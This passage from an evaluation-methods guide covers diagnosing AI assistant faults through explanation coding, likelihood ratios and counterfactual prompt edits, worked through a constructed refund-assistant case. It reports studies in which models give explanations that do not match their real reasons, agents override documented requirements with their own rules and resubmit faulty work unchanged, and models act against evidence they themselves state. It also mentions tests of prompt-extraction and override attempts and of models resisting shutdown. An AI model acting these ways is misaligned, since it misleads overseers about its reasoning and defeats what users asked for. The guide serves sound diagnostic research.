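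Asking for the evidence first can make an explanation look better without making it more faithful. In another condition, Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to list the words that had caused their answer and then to edit only words from that list. They compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence. The results for one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-32B, on film reviews show the pattern clearly:

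| How the model edited the review | Edits that changed its answer | Closeness to the original (0 to 1) | Share of changes inside human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversation | 92.0% | 0.742 | 42.5% |
| Same conversation | 93.5% | 0.827 | 47.7% |
| After listing the causal words | 82.4% | 0.897 | 60.2% |

Listing the words first gave the closest match to human evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations. It also gave the edits closest to the original text in 15. But in 13 combinations, these edits changed the answer less often than those from the same-conversation condition. Compared with the separate-conversation condition, they changed the answer more often in 11 combinations and less often in 9. For the three largest Qwen models, listing the words first changed the answer least often of all the methods on both tasks.

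Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that these explanations reflect the structure of the prompt more than the basis of the decision. Success may also have fallen partly because a model was not allowed to change an important word that it had left off its list. If an explanation cites the evidence a person would cite, a team looking for faults may not notice that the model used something else.

### One sample or many

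Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that repeated runs can differ in their reasons as well as their answers, and removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to support claims about what caused a decision, because the model could have written many others. They keep the first part of a trace and have the model write the rest repeatedly, which shows how much the first part affects the outcome. This requires access to the raw trace.

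One sample can suggest a cause, but measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes many more. If the assistant refuses a request in 10 of 20 runs, the true rate is plausibly between about 30% and 70%. With 50 refusals in 100 runs, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Setting the temperature to zero makes runs more alike but hides the variation that customers would see if the deployed system uses a higher temperature.

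The team should sample answers and explanations separately. It could run the request 20 times and then ask for five explanations of each answer, each in a new copy of the conversation. If the five explanations of one refusal give five different reasons, at most one of them can be the main reason for that refusal. If the explanations of each refusal agree but the reasons differ between refusals, the assistant may be refusing for different reasons on different runs.

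### A record to copy

The team should make a record for every sample, including refusals and dull explanations, because keeping only the striking ones makes a fault look more common than it is. This one uses constructed entries for the refused refund:

| Entry | What to save | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Everything the model received, including system instructions, tool descriptions and attachments | `refund-0417-input.json`, with the photograph and policy version 12 |
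| Model version | The full identifier and the date of the run | `shop-assistant-2026-09-14`, run on 2 October 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning mode and effort, and whether the trace is visible | Temperature 0.7; limit 4,096 tokens; reasoning on, medium effort; summary only |
| Raw output | The unedited answer, any tool calls, and the reason the output stopped | "Refund refused", no tool calls, normal stop |
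| Explanation | The unedited text, labelled as a trace, a summary of a trace or a post-hoc explanation | Post-hoc: "The policy says that this part cannot fail." |
| How the team obtained it | The exact question, its place in the conversation, and what earlier text the model could see | Good question above, asked first, same conversation, trace not sent back |
| Number of samples | Answers, explanations per answer, and any failed or refused requests | 20 answers, 5 explanations each, 3 requests for an explanation refused |

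## Reading explanations for priorities that override evidence

Once its records are in order, the team can read the explanations for signs that a priority overrode the evidence. Two common mistakes are accepting a bad answer because the reasons sound good and blaming an error on a phrase that appears just as often when the model is right.

### Judge the behaviour first

Before reading a model's explanation, a reader should decide whether the answer was right. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

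Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured this with high-school graduates and problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, as correct or incorrect. Different groups of 25 saw different explanations. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

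| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear-cut. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only two to five percentage points, and with fewer than 100 judgements behind each figure, that could be chance. People who saw the trace were also right as often overall (60.4%) as people who saw both sides.

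Results from other experiments also conflict. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations helped people with questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. Participants overruled 47.5% of the model's wrong answers when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no increase in over-reliance in a fact-checking experiment, where participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

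Explanations do not always mislead, but a reader can't tell in advance when they will. Writing down a verdict before reading the explanation takes little effort and keeps a persuasive explanation from swaying it. If the explanation then points out something the reader overlooked, such as an exclusion in the refund policy, the reader can add a revised verdict and keep the original.

### Coding one explanation

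Coding an explanation means assigning it to a category by fixed rules, so that someone else can check the result. The team can do it in five steps:

1. Read only the input and the answer. Write down whether the answer is right, wrong or unclear, and which evidence settles the matter.
2. Open the explanation. Note whether the model states that evidence correctly, misstates it or leaves it out.
3. Copy any words that put a rule, goal, belief or authority above the evidence.
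4. Note whether the answer follows from the stated reasoning, even if the reasoning is bad.
5. Choose a code, or "none of the above".

It is better if one person does the first step and someone else does the rest without seeing the verdict. A reader who knows an answer was wrong may find fault with reasoning they would have accepted if the answer had been right.

The "none of the above" option matters because readers who have to choose among unsuitable categories can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Transect* (2026), a paper on a tool for analysing logs of AI agents, makes this point about language models that classify behaviour.

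Here are five constructed explanations from the refund assistant. In every case, the photograph clearly shows a broken hinge and the assistant refuses the refund.

| Explanation | Evidence | Ranked above it | Does the refusal follow? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The photo shows a snapped hinge, but under the policy this part cannot fail." | Stated correctly | A sentence in the policy | Yes | Possible priority override |
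| "The photo shows an intact hinge." | Misstated | Nothing | Yes | Misread evidence |
| "The customer has sent no proof of damage." | Left out | Nothing | Yes | Missed evidence |
| "The hinge has snapped, so a refund is due." | Stated correctly | Nothing | No | Right decision not carried out |
| "I weighed the photo and the policy and decided against a refund." | Mentioned but not described | Unclear | Unclear | None of the above |

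Only the first explanation suggests that a priority overrode the evidence, and even that stated reason may not be the real one. The other refusals look the same as the first to the customer but would need different repairs. For example, rewriting the policy would not help an assistant that misreads photographs.

The sheet needs separate columns for stating the evidence and following it because models often do one without the other. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from scientific data. When the researchers withdrew the evidence behind an answer, agents often reported that the data no longer supported the answer, then gave it anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents changed their answer to match in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%.

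### Missed, misranked or not carried out

Kariyappa and Suh have worked out a similar procedure in detail for conflicts between instructions. They rank sources in a fixed order of authority: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the user, then earlier conversation, then the output of tools. If I is the set of all instructions in a conversation, the set A that the model should follow is

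A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with i}.

The model should drop every instruction that conflicts with one from a higher source. If the system prompt requires answers only in English and the user asks for French, A contains the system prompt's instruction but not the user's request.

When a response violates A, Kariyappa and Suh look for the earliest stage at which the trace or the response goes wrong:

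1. Instruction identification fails if the trace omits or misstates an instruction in A.
2. Conflict resolution fails if the trace includes the relevant instructions but reaches the wrong set, for example by ranking the user above the system prompt.
3. Response realisation fails if the trace reaches the right set and the response violates it anyway.

Kariyappa and Suh can tell which instruction should take priority from its source, but the source alone doesn't settle which evidence should. "The hinge cannot fail" is a factual claim from an authoritative document, and a photograph can refute it however much authority the document has. A team looking for overrides therefore has to write down what should outrank what in each case before it reads the traces.

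Kariyappa and Suh used test conversations in which the user's last message conflicted with the system prompt, and inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between the two. At each depth they had 541 rule-following examples, with conflicts over things like capital letters or the number of bullet points. They also had 1,860 safety examples, in which the user tried to extract a secret or override a protective instruction. A program checked the responses. A language model then discarded failures where the program had checked for something the instruction did not clearly require, and read the traces of the remaining failures.

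Failures generally became more common as the conflicting instructions moved further apart, especially in the rule-following examples. The kind of failure depended on the model:

- Gemma-4-31B-IT failed fairly rarely at rule-following, and missed instructions accounted for more of its failures as conversations grew. It did well on safety at every depth.
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly misranked the instructions in short rule-following conversations and increasingly missed them in long ones. It failed more often on safety, mainly by misranking.
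- Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often on safety as conversations grew, and usually after its trace had reached the right decision.

A team that read only Qwen's short rule-following conversations would conclude that the model needs help ranking instructions. That help would not fix most of its failures in long conversations, so the sample should cover the conversation lengths and kinds of request that the deployed system handles.

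Kariyappa and Suh caution that a trace is diagnostic evidence, not an infallible record, and this caution applies particularly to missed instructions. In a smaller experiment, they told Gemma to answer only in English and then had the user ask for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length, an ability they use to build monitors that reduce such failures. So a model may still be able to find an instruction that is missing from its trace.

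The line between missing an instruction and misranking it is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A trace that contains both instructions but overlooks the conflict between them is by definition a failure of conflict resolution, but Kariyappa and Suh's labeling rule counts it as a failure of identification. Some of the instructions counted as missed in long conversations may therefore have been in the trace. They also report no comparison between the model that read the traces and human readers.

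### Three audits of ignored evidence

Agents that write software can override evidence when they act, whatever reasons they give. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models software and research tasks with incomplete instructions. The agents could find the missing requirements in the project's files and test runs. They could submit their work up to four times, and after each failed attempt a simulated user described something that had gone wrong. The researchers audited 100 failed episodes and judged that in 72 of them, the main cause was that the agent had mishandled evidence about what the task required.

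| How the agent mishandled the evidence | Episodes |
|---|---|
| It replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it | 25 |
| Its own test run printed the violation, but it never fixed the problem | 21 |
| It fixed the reported instance but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| It followed the user's mistaken belief against the project's records | 10 |
| It never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |

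In another 4 episodes the agent broke something that had been working, and in the remaining 24 it collapsed, for instance by repeating the same action.

Of the 72 episodes, 35 come closest to being priority overrides. In these, the agent put its own rule or the user's mistaken belief ahead of the project's records. The other failures may have different causes. An agent that didn't act on a violation in its own test output may have overlooked it, and one that never ran the decisive test didn't have the evidence.

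Liu and colleagues read trajectories, which are logs of an agent's actions and its tools' outputs. Trajectories are good evidence of what an agent did with information, but weaker evidence of why. On one task, for example, the user reported faults, but GPT-5.6-Sol checked its work against its own interpretation of the requirements and twice resubmitted it unchanged. To find out which rule an agent like this is putting ahead of the evidence, a team would also need to read the reasons it gives.

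In medical AI systems, an agent's assigned specialty can override the evidence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. A separate language model audited what the agents wrote, including their answers, explanations and summaries of the discussion. It found authority bias in 28.76% of cases. In one case, two specialist agents gave answer A about a pelvic scan, but the agent that combined their views chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it.

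Zhu and colleagues count an agent's agreement with a specialist as authority bias only when the agent relies on the specialist's role instead of checking the image or the case notes. The refund team can apply the same rule. An assistant may have overridden the evidence if it uses the policy as a reason not to consider the photograph, but citing the policy is not enough to show this.

Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of first summaries and 68.75% of third summaries. Several of the systems stop once the agents agree, so the cases that reached a third summary were probably harder or more contested. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents became more deferential as they talked.

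*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) found that models can notice the decisive evidence and still give it too little weight. The researchers copied 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and added one serious flaw to each copy. They then asked models which design in each pair was sounder, showing the pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders for 77.9% of pairs.

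Ebadian and colleagues examined the models' choices and the reasons they gave, concentrating on cases where a model preferred the flawed design. In one case, the model noticed that image captions leaked information into the experiment, but it called the leak minor and preferred that design because the design disclosed the leak. Other models preferred a flawed design because it followed common practice or gave more detail. This part of the study is qualitative, so it shows that such overrides happen but not how often.

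Comparing the two orders also revealed reasons that a model did not apply consistently. One model called a design's exclusion of failed runs a red flag when the original came first, but praised the same exclusion when the original came second. Someone who read only one of these explanations could have mistaken it for a settled principle.

The researchers' own labels were not always right either. Based on a review by people with graduate training in machine learning, they estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. But only 66% of the reviewed pairs that three leading models all got wrong were valid. In the other third, the supposed flaw was not clearly a flaw. A team should ask a second person to check that a model's most puzzling failures are real before looking for the bad reasoning behind them.

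### Read the successes too

Kariyappa and Suh diagnosed only failures, as did Liu and colleagues. That is enough to learn how often a pattern occurs in failures, but to learn whether the pattern is related to failure, a team also needs to know how often it occurs in successes.

Suppose the refund team has coded 160 explanations, 40 from wrongful refusals and 120 from correct decisions, and two patterns stand out. In one, the assistant treats a sentence in the policy as a fact about the product, as in "this part cannot fail". In the other, it only cites the policy.

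| Pattern | Failures | Successes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a policy sentence as fact | 18 of 40 (45%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | 0.45 / 0.05 = 9 |
| Cites the policy | 30 of 40 (75%) | 84 of 120 (70%) | 0.75 / 0.70 ≈ 1.07 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of failures with the pattern divided by the share of successes with it. A ratio of 1 means the pattern doesn't help distinguish failures from successes. The assistant cites the policy almost as often when it is right as when it is wrong, but someone who read only the failures would probably start with the citations, because they appear in 30 of the 40. In this sample, 25% of all decisions are failures, compared with 26% (30 of 114) of those whose explanations cite the policy and 75% (18 of 24) of those whose explanations treat a policy sentence as fact.

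With so few cases, the ratio of 9 is imprecise, and anything from about 4 to 21 is plausible. It could also be misleading, because explanations of refusals naturally contain reasons for refusing, so the phrase might be common in explanations of correct refusals too. The team should therefore compare wrongful refusals with correct ones. If only 20 of the 120 successes were refusals and all six uses of the phrase came from those, the rate among correct refusals would be 30% and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

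A team that tries dozens of patterns will also find some with high ratios by chance. It can guard against this by looking for patterns in half of its records and calculating the ratios on the other half.

Some patterns in published audits are too common to be of much use. Zhu and colleagues found that agents repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases, so repetition can hardly separate good decisions from bad ones. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out scientific tasks. They had a language model label each step in the agents' traces, which included reasoning and actions, as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, updating a belief and so on. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it.

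That rate was higher on tasks that followed a set workflow (82%) than on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), yet the agents generally did better on the workflow tasks. Not every result has to change what an agent does next, especially when the procedure is fixed. Deciding whether ignored evidence caused the failures would require comparing failed and successful runs of the same task.

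A model's correct choices can also make one explanation of its failures less likely. When a model in the *Tampered ML* experiment chose the original design in only one of the two orders, Ebadian and colleagues checked its reasons for the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the added flaw in 92.0% of these cases, and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. These models could usually identify the flaw, so inability to do so is unlikely to explain most of their wrong choices in the other order. That makes it more likely that they gave the flaw too little weight, although the other order may also have made them less likely to notice it.

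### Using a language model as the reader

People can code 160 explanations by hand. A team with many thousands will want a language model to code them, and must first check how often the model's codes match those of human readers.

Two people should code the same sample independently, without seeing the model's codes. Simple agreement between them can look better than it is, because two readers who rarely use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

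κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each code 10% of explanations as overrides and agree on 90% of them all. Chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. If people can't agree on what counts as an override, the team should clarify its definition before blaming the model.

Zhu and colleagues checked their auditor on 400 examples. For each of ten failure modes, they took 20 examples that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not, and had three medical experts judge each one. Judged by the experts' majority verdict on each example, the auditor raised 48 false alarms and missed 6 real failures. It did best on questions with an easily checked answer, such as whether an agent's specialty suited the case. It did worse at judging whether the case supported an agent's statement,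 which the experts also found relatively hard.

The paper gives the auditor's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flagged, as 0.965. That figure depends on half the sample being flagged. Of the flagged examples, 24% were false alarms, and of the unflagged ones, 3% were misses. If a model with the same error rates flagged 50 of 1,000 explanations, about 38 of those flags would be correct, but it would miss about 29 overrides among the other 950, so it would find only 57% of all overrides. A team should therefore check flagged and unflagged explanations separately, and weight the results by how common each group is in the full set.

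A model's codes are easier to check when it answers narrow questions. Kariyappa and Suh asked their judge whether the model under study had identified each instruction, recognised the conflict and ranked the instructions correctly in its trace, then used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a category. A reader who disputes the category can see which answer produced it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists several choices that researchers have not settled, including whether a model does better when it looks for one behaviour at a time or several at once. A team that has human labels can test both approaches against them.

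The judge in Kariyappa and Suh's experiment was told that the response had failed. That is reasonable for locating a known failure, but a model coding explanations to estimate likelihood ratios should not be told which answers were wrong, because it may then search the failures more thoroughly for overrides. A team should also check separately how well a model codes its own explanations. Ríos-García and colleagues, for example, labeled the traces with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models that had produced them.

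### Factors that no explanation mentions

Even perfect coding of explanations covers only what they mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They looked for factors that changed the decisions but that the models did not cite as reasons in their traces. The factors they found included an applicant's fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

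As with planted hints, the team should therefore never mark a factor on the coding sheet as "had no effect" just because the explanation doesn't mention it. The team should also look for other possible causes in the inputs. It can compare failed and successful requests for differences in price, type of product, the customer's language or anything else that should not affect the decision.

### A ranked list of hypotheses

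The team can now combine what it found in the explanations and the inputs. This constructed list continues the example of 40 failures and 120 successes:

| Rank | Hypothesis | Failures | Successes | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant lets the policy's claims about products override photographs | 18 | 6 | Deleting the sentence about hinges turns refusals into refunds |
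| 2 | The assistant misreads dark photographs | 8 | 3 | A brighter photograph of the same break turns refusals into refunds |
| 3 | The assistant refuses expensive items more readily | 22 | 36 | Lowering the price turns refusals into refunds |

The first two hypotheses have similar likelihood ratios, 9 and 8, but the first could account for more than twice as many failures. The third has a ratio of about 1.8, and no explanation mentions price. It stays on the list because the lack of a mention is weak evidence against it and a price is easy to change. Citing the policy is not on the list, although it appears in more failures than any of these.

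## Testing an explanation by changing the input

The refund team's leading hypothesis is that the assistant lets the policy's claims about products override photographs. To test it, the team can delete the sentence about hinges from a failed request and run the request again. The team first has to decide which results would count against the hypothesis.

### From a reason to a prediction

"I refused because the policy says this part cannot fail" implies that the assistant would refuse less often without that sentence, but not how much less. If refusals dropped from 90% to 80%, a supporter of the explanation could call that a success and a sceptic could call it noise. The team can prevent this argument by writing down four things before it runs the edited request:

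1. **The behaviour**, as a yes/no question about a single response: "Does the assistant refuse the refund?"
2. **The baseline:** the assistant refuses in 27 of 30 runs of the original request (90%).
3. **The edit:** delete "The hinge cannot fail." and change nothing else.
4. **The prediction:** refusals will fall by at least 50 percentage points. A change of 15 points or less will count against the hypothesis, and anything in between will leave it undecided.

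The question must stay the same throughout. Before running the edited request, the team needs to decide whether the assistant asking for a second photograph would count as a refusal.

The team should also write down what each rival hypothesis predicts. If the assistant misreads dark photographs, for example, deleting the sentence should change little and brightening the picture should change a lot. An experiment in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this step is worth the effort. The experiment gave seven language models the log of an investigation into a simulated gene network with a hidden fault, and asked which of two candidate faults was the real one. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when they also received a list of what each candidate predicted for every test in the log, but only 51% to 74% of the time when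 they had to work out the predictions themselves.

### Kinds of edit

Deleting the sentence is only one of several useful edits.

| Edit | In the refund case | Expected result if the sentence overrides the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the factor | Delete "The hinge cannot fail." | Refusals fall by at least 50 points |
| Replace it | "The hinge is made of brass." | Refusals fall by at least 50 points |
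| Reverse it | "The hinge can fail." | Refusals fall by at least 50 points |
| Clarify its rank | Keep the sentence and add "If a photograph contradicts this document, go by the photograph." | Refusals fall by at least 50 points |
| Paraphrase the rest | Reword everything except the sentence | Refusals change by 15 points or less |
| Control edit | Delete a sentence of similar length about the lamp's cable | Refusals change by 15 points or less |

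Replacing part of a prompt is useful when deleting it would change the task. In a case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked for an alternate history and described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator", but Qwen3-8B wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. Deleting Wilson would have changed the task, but the investigators could still give the character a fictional name. When they did, the peace-seeking portrayal appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the user's description.

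Reversing the sentence checks whether the assistant responds to its meaning. If the original sentence matters only because it draws attention to hinges, "The hinge can fail." might have much the same effect. The team can also test in the opposite direction, by inserting the original sentence into a request that the assistant normally grants. In the experiment by Gogleva and colleagues, AI agents investigated the gene networks by raising or lowering the activity of individual genes. Agents that tested the faulty component in both directions identified the fault in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they tested it in only one. The second test may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that already suspected the right gene was probably more likely to test it in both directions.

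Deleting the sentence doesn't show whether it outweighs the photograph or makes the assistant misread it. Clarifying the rank, by telling the assistant to go by the photograph, helps distinguish these cases because it should work in the first and do little in the second. Experiments on models that resist being shut down have used the same kind of edit. But the instruction could also stop refusals that have another cause, such as a high price. A fix can work without a correct diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 of the medium-difficulty gene networks to health but scored only 55% on identifying what was wrong with them, because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. Even if the rank edit works, the team therefore needs support from the deletion and reversal edits before calling it a diagnosis.

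The team can also ask the assistant, in a separate copy of the request, whether the hinge in the photograph is broken. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale, asking models to choose an agent's next action from a list and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong choices came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. However, in the simulated environments, 5% to 42% of a model's "wrong" actions were as good as the official answer. If the assistant says that the hinge is broken and still refuses, it is less likely to have misread the photograph, although it may not have used that fact when it made the decision.

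Without a control edit, a team can mistake the effect of editing the input for the effect of the factor being tested. Li and colleagues tested whether models failed because the facts they needed were scattered through a long record of events. JEV, a commercial model that picks actions without writing reasoning, chose the correct action 79.1% of the time when given only the record. Adding a short summary of the relevant facts raised this to 97.4%. Adding a summary of irrelevant facts in the same format lowered it to 75.1%, so the improvement did not come from the added text alone.

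### The CHIVE pipeline

Karvonen and colleagues published an automated version of this procedure in August 2026. CHIVE, which stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots.
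2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses, and writes a yes/no question to detect each one.
3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answers the yes/no question for every response.
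4. **Verify.** A judge that did not run the experiments scores how well they support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. For the evaluation data, the researchers averaged five such scores and kept investigations that reached at least 8.

The review in the last step is only partly independent, because the judge is also Opus 4.6 and may miss the same errors as the investigator.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the agent's written explanations, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. They express these effects as claims such as "renaming these parameters changes how often the error occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are still plausible, since the agent had considered each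 of them worth testing.

Three filters then remove claims that would be hard to interpret:

- **Concreteness.** A language model rates how specific the proposed mechanism is, and vague ones drop out, such as a mixture of story elements that makes a certain character name more likely.
- **Reproducibility.** A second agent carries out the edit again from a written description. About 90% of claims pass.
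- **A single change.** A model that does not know the result compares the two prompts and flags edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% pass this filter too.

For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims. The remaining set favours behaviours with a clean, nameable cause, so some faults a team meets may give less clear results. The thresholds also exclude rarer behaviours. An edit that eliminates a behaviour with a 30% baseline lowers the rate by only 30 points, so a claim about that edit can never count as true.

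An investigation in the evaluation data cost about $1.90 in Claude fees: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judge. A lighter version with 10 responses per prompt, fewer experiments and one judge score cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE to evaluate interpretability tools and to train models to predict their own behaviour, but at these prices a team could also use it for routine debugging.

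### What the randomNum experiment shows

CHIVE produced the earlier example in which Gemma misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min). Besides renaming the parameters to a and b, the agent tried other names and tested several rival explanations.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed (a and min) | 17% |
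| Only min renamed (max and offset) | 7% |
| Renamed multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to look for bugs | 43% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |

Renaming the parameters a and b cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, a difference of 83 percentage points. Because both rates come from samples, the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller. Newcombe's method gives a range for it. It starts with a 95% interval from l to u around each observed rate p, using a formula known as the Wilson interval, and then combines the two:

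lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Here the Wilson intervals are about 70% to 95% for the original names and 1% to 17% for a and b. The interval for the difference is therefore about 62 to 92 points. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, a statistics paper on diagnostic tests, describes the same method.

Renaming the parameters had a large effect on this prompt, and chance is not a credible explanation. The function alone produced the error just as often as the full script did, so the surrounding code is not necessary to cause it. The two partial renamings show that the error occurs at a high rate only when both max and min are used as parameter names.

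The experiment does not show that the same names cause Gemma to make errors in other scripts. Also, on the yes/no question, a response counts as free of the error if it gives the correct range or no range at all. In principle, Gemma could have made fewer errors with a and b partly by omitting the range. Reading some of those responses would help check this.

Some of the agent's conclusions about the rival explanations are too strong. One explanation was that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful. The agent marked this "refuted" because the error persisted in 43% of responses when the prompt asked for bugs. But the error rate had fallen by about half, a drop of 43 points with an interval of roughly 19 to 61, so asking for bugs almost certainly had some effect. By CHIVE's own thresholds, this test is undecided. The explanatory comment lowered the rate by 13 points, with an interval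 from a 7-point rise to a 33-point fall, so it may have helped considerably or not at all.

### How many samples to take

Thirty samples are enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the randomNum case. They are less useful for measuring a moderate effect precisely. This table shows the 95% interval for an observed drop from 90% to 40%:

| Runs of each version | Interval for the drop of 50 points |
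|---|---|
| 10 | 8 to 75 points |
| 30 | 26 to 67 points |
| 100 | 38 to 60 points |

Rare failures take more runs to test. If the assistant wrongly refuses a request 10% of the time and an edit eliminates these refusals, 30 runs of each version would typically show 3 refusals against 0. The 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The interval is about 4 to 17 percentage points if there are 10 refusals in 100 runs against 0 in 100.

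The usual textbook interval works poorly on samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes/no outcomes. If a behaviour appears in all 30 responses, the textbook interval has no width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. Newcombe compared eleven methods of calculating an interval for the difference between two rates, mostly with groups of 5 to 50. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, he found that his intervals contained the true difference more reliably than those from simpler methods.

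Testing many hypotheses makes false successes more likely. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, two batches of 30 runs will differ by 50 percentage points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons. With batches of 10, a difference that large occurs in about 4% of comparisons, and a team that compares 15 useless edits with the same baseline has roughly a 30% chance of at least one false success. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of tests, so 15 tests require 99.7% intervals instead of 95% ones. The randomNum result still holds after this correction, with an interval of about 48 to 94 points, well above zero.

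The team should also collect a new baseline before it tests any edits. If it picks the requests that the assistant refused most often last week, some will have been refused unusually often by chance, and their refusal rates will fall this week without any edit. CHIVE reuses the responses from its screening step as the baseline, which may slightly exaggerate some effects. The team should alternate runs of the original and edited requests, because a provider can change a hosted model at any time. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 of JEV's decisions five days later, 96.3% matched the originals.

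### Causes that hide each other

An edit can have no effect even though the factor it removes is a real cause. Suppose the refund assistant's instructions also include "Refuse any claim that the policy does not clearly support", and that either this instruction or the sentence about hinges is enough to produce a refusal. The constructed refusal rates might look like this:

| | Instruction kept | Instruction removed |
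|---|---|---|
| Sentence about hinges kept | 96% | 92% |
| Sentence about hinges removed | 94% | 10% |

Removing the sentence alone lowers refusals by 2 points, removing the instruction alone lowers them by 4, and removing both lowers them by 86. A team that tested only single edits would reject both hypotheses.

*DAAF* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing faults in AI agents, deals with this by averaging an edit's effect over the different orders in which one could apply the edits. If R is the outcome and B is the set of edits applied before edit c in a random order, the effect of c is

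φ(c) = average of [R(B and c) − R(B)].

In the refund example, removing the sentence lowers refusals by 2 points if done before removing the instruction and by 82 if done after it, an average of 42. The average for the instruction is 44. Averaging therefore correctly identifies both as important.

The average still does not show how two causes combine. In the randomNum case, the error was common only when both names were present, which is the opposite of the refund example. Changing max alone lowered the error rate by 70 points and changing min alone lowered it by 80, so a team that had tried only one of these edits would have blamed a single name. Yet the averages are about 37 and 47 points, similar to those in the refund example. (These averages treat "offset" and "b" as equally neutral names.) A team that suspects two factors interact should therefore look at all four combinations.

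Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical, since ten factors have 1,024 combinations. A sensible compromise is to test pairs that explanations mention together, and to try removing several suspected factors at once when no single edit stops the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, the team can put the factors back one at a time.

### Fresh inputs

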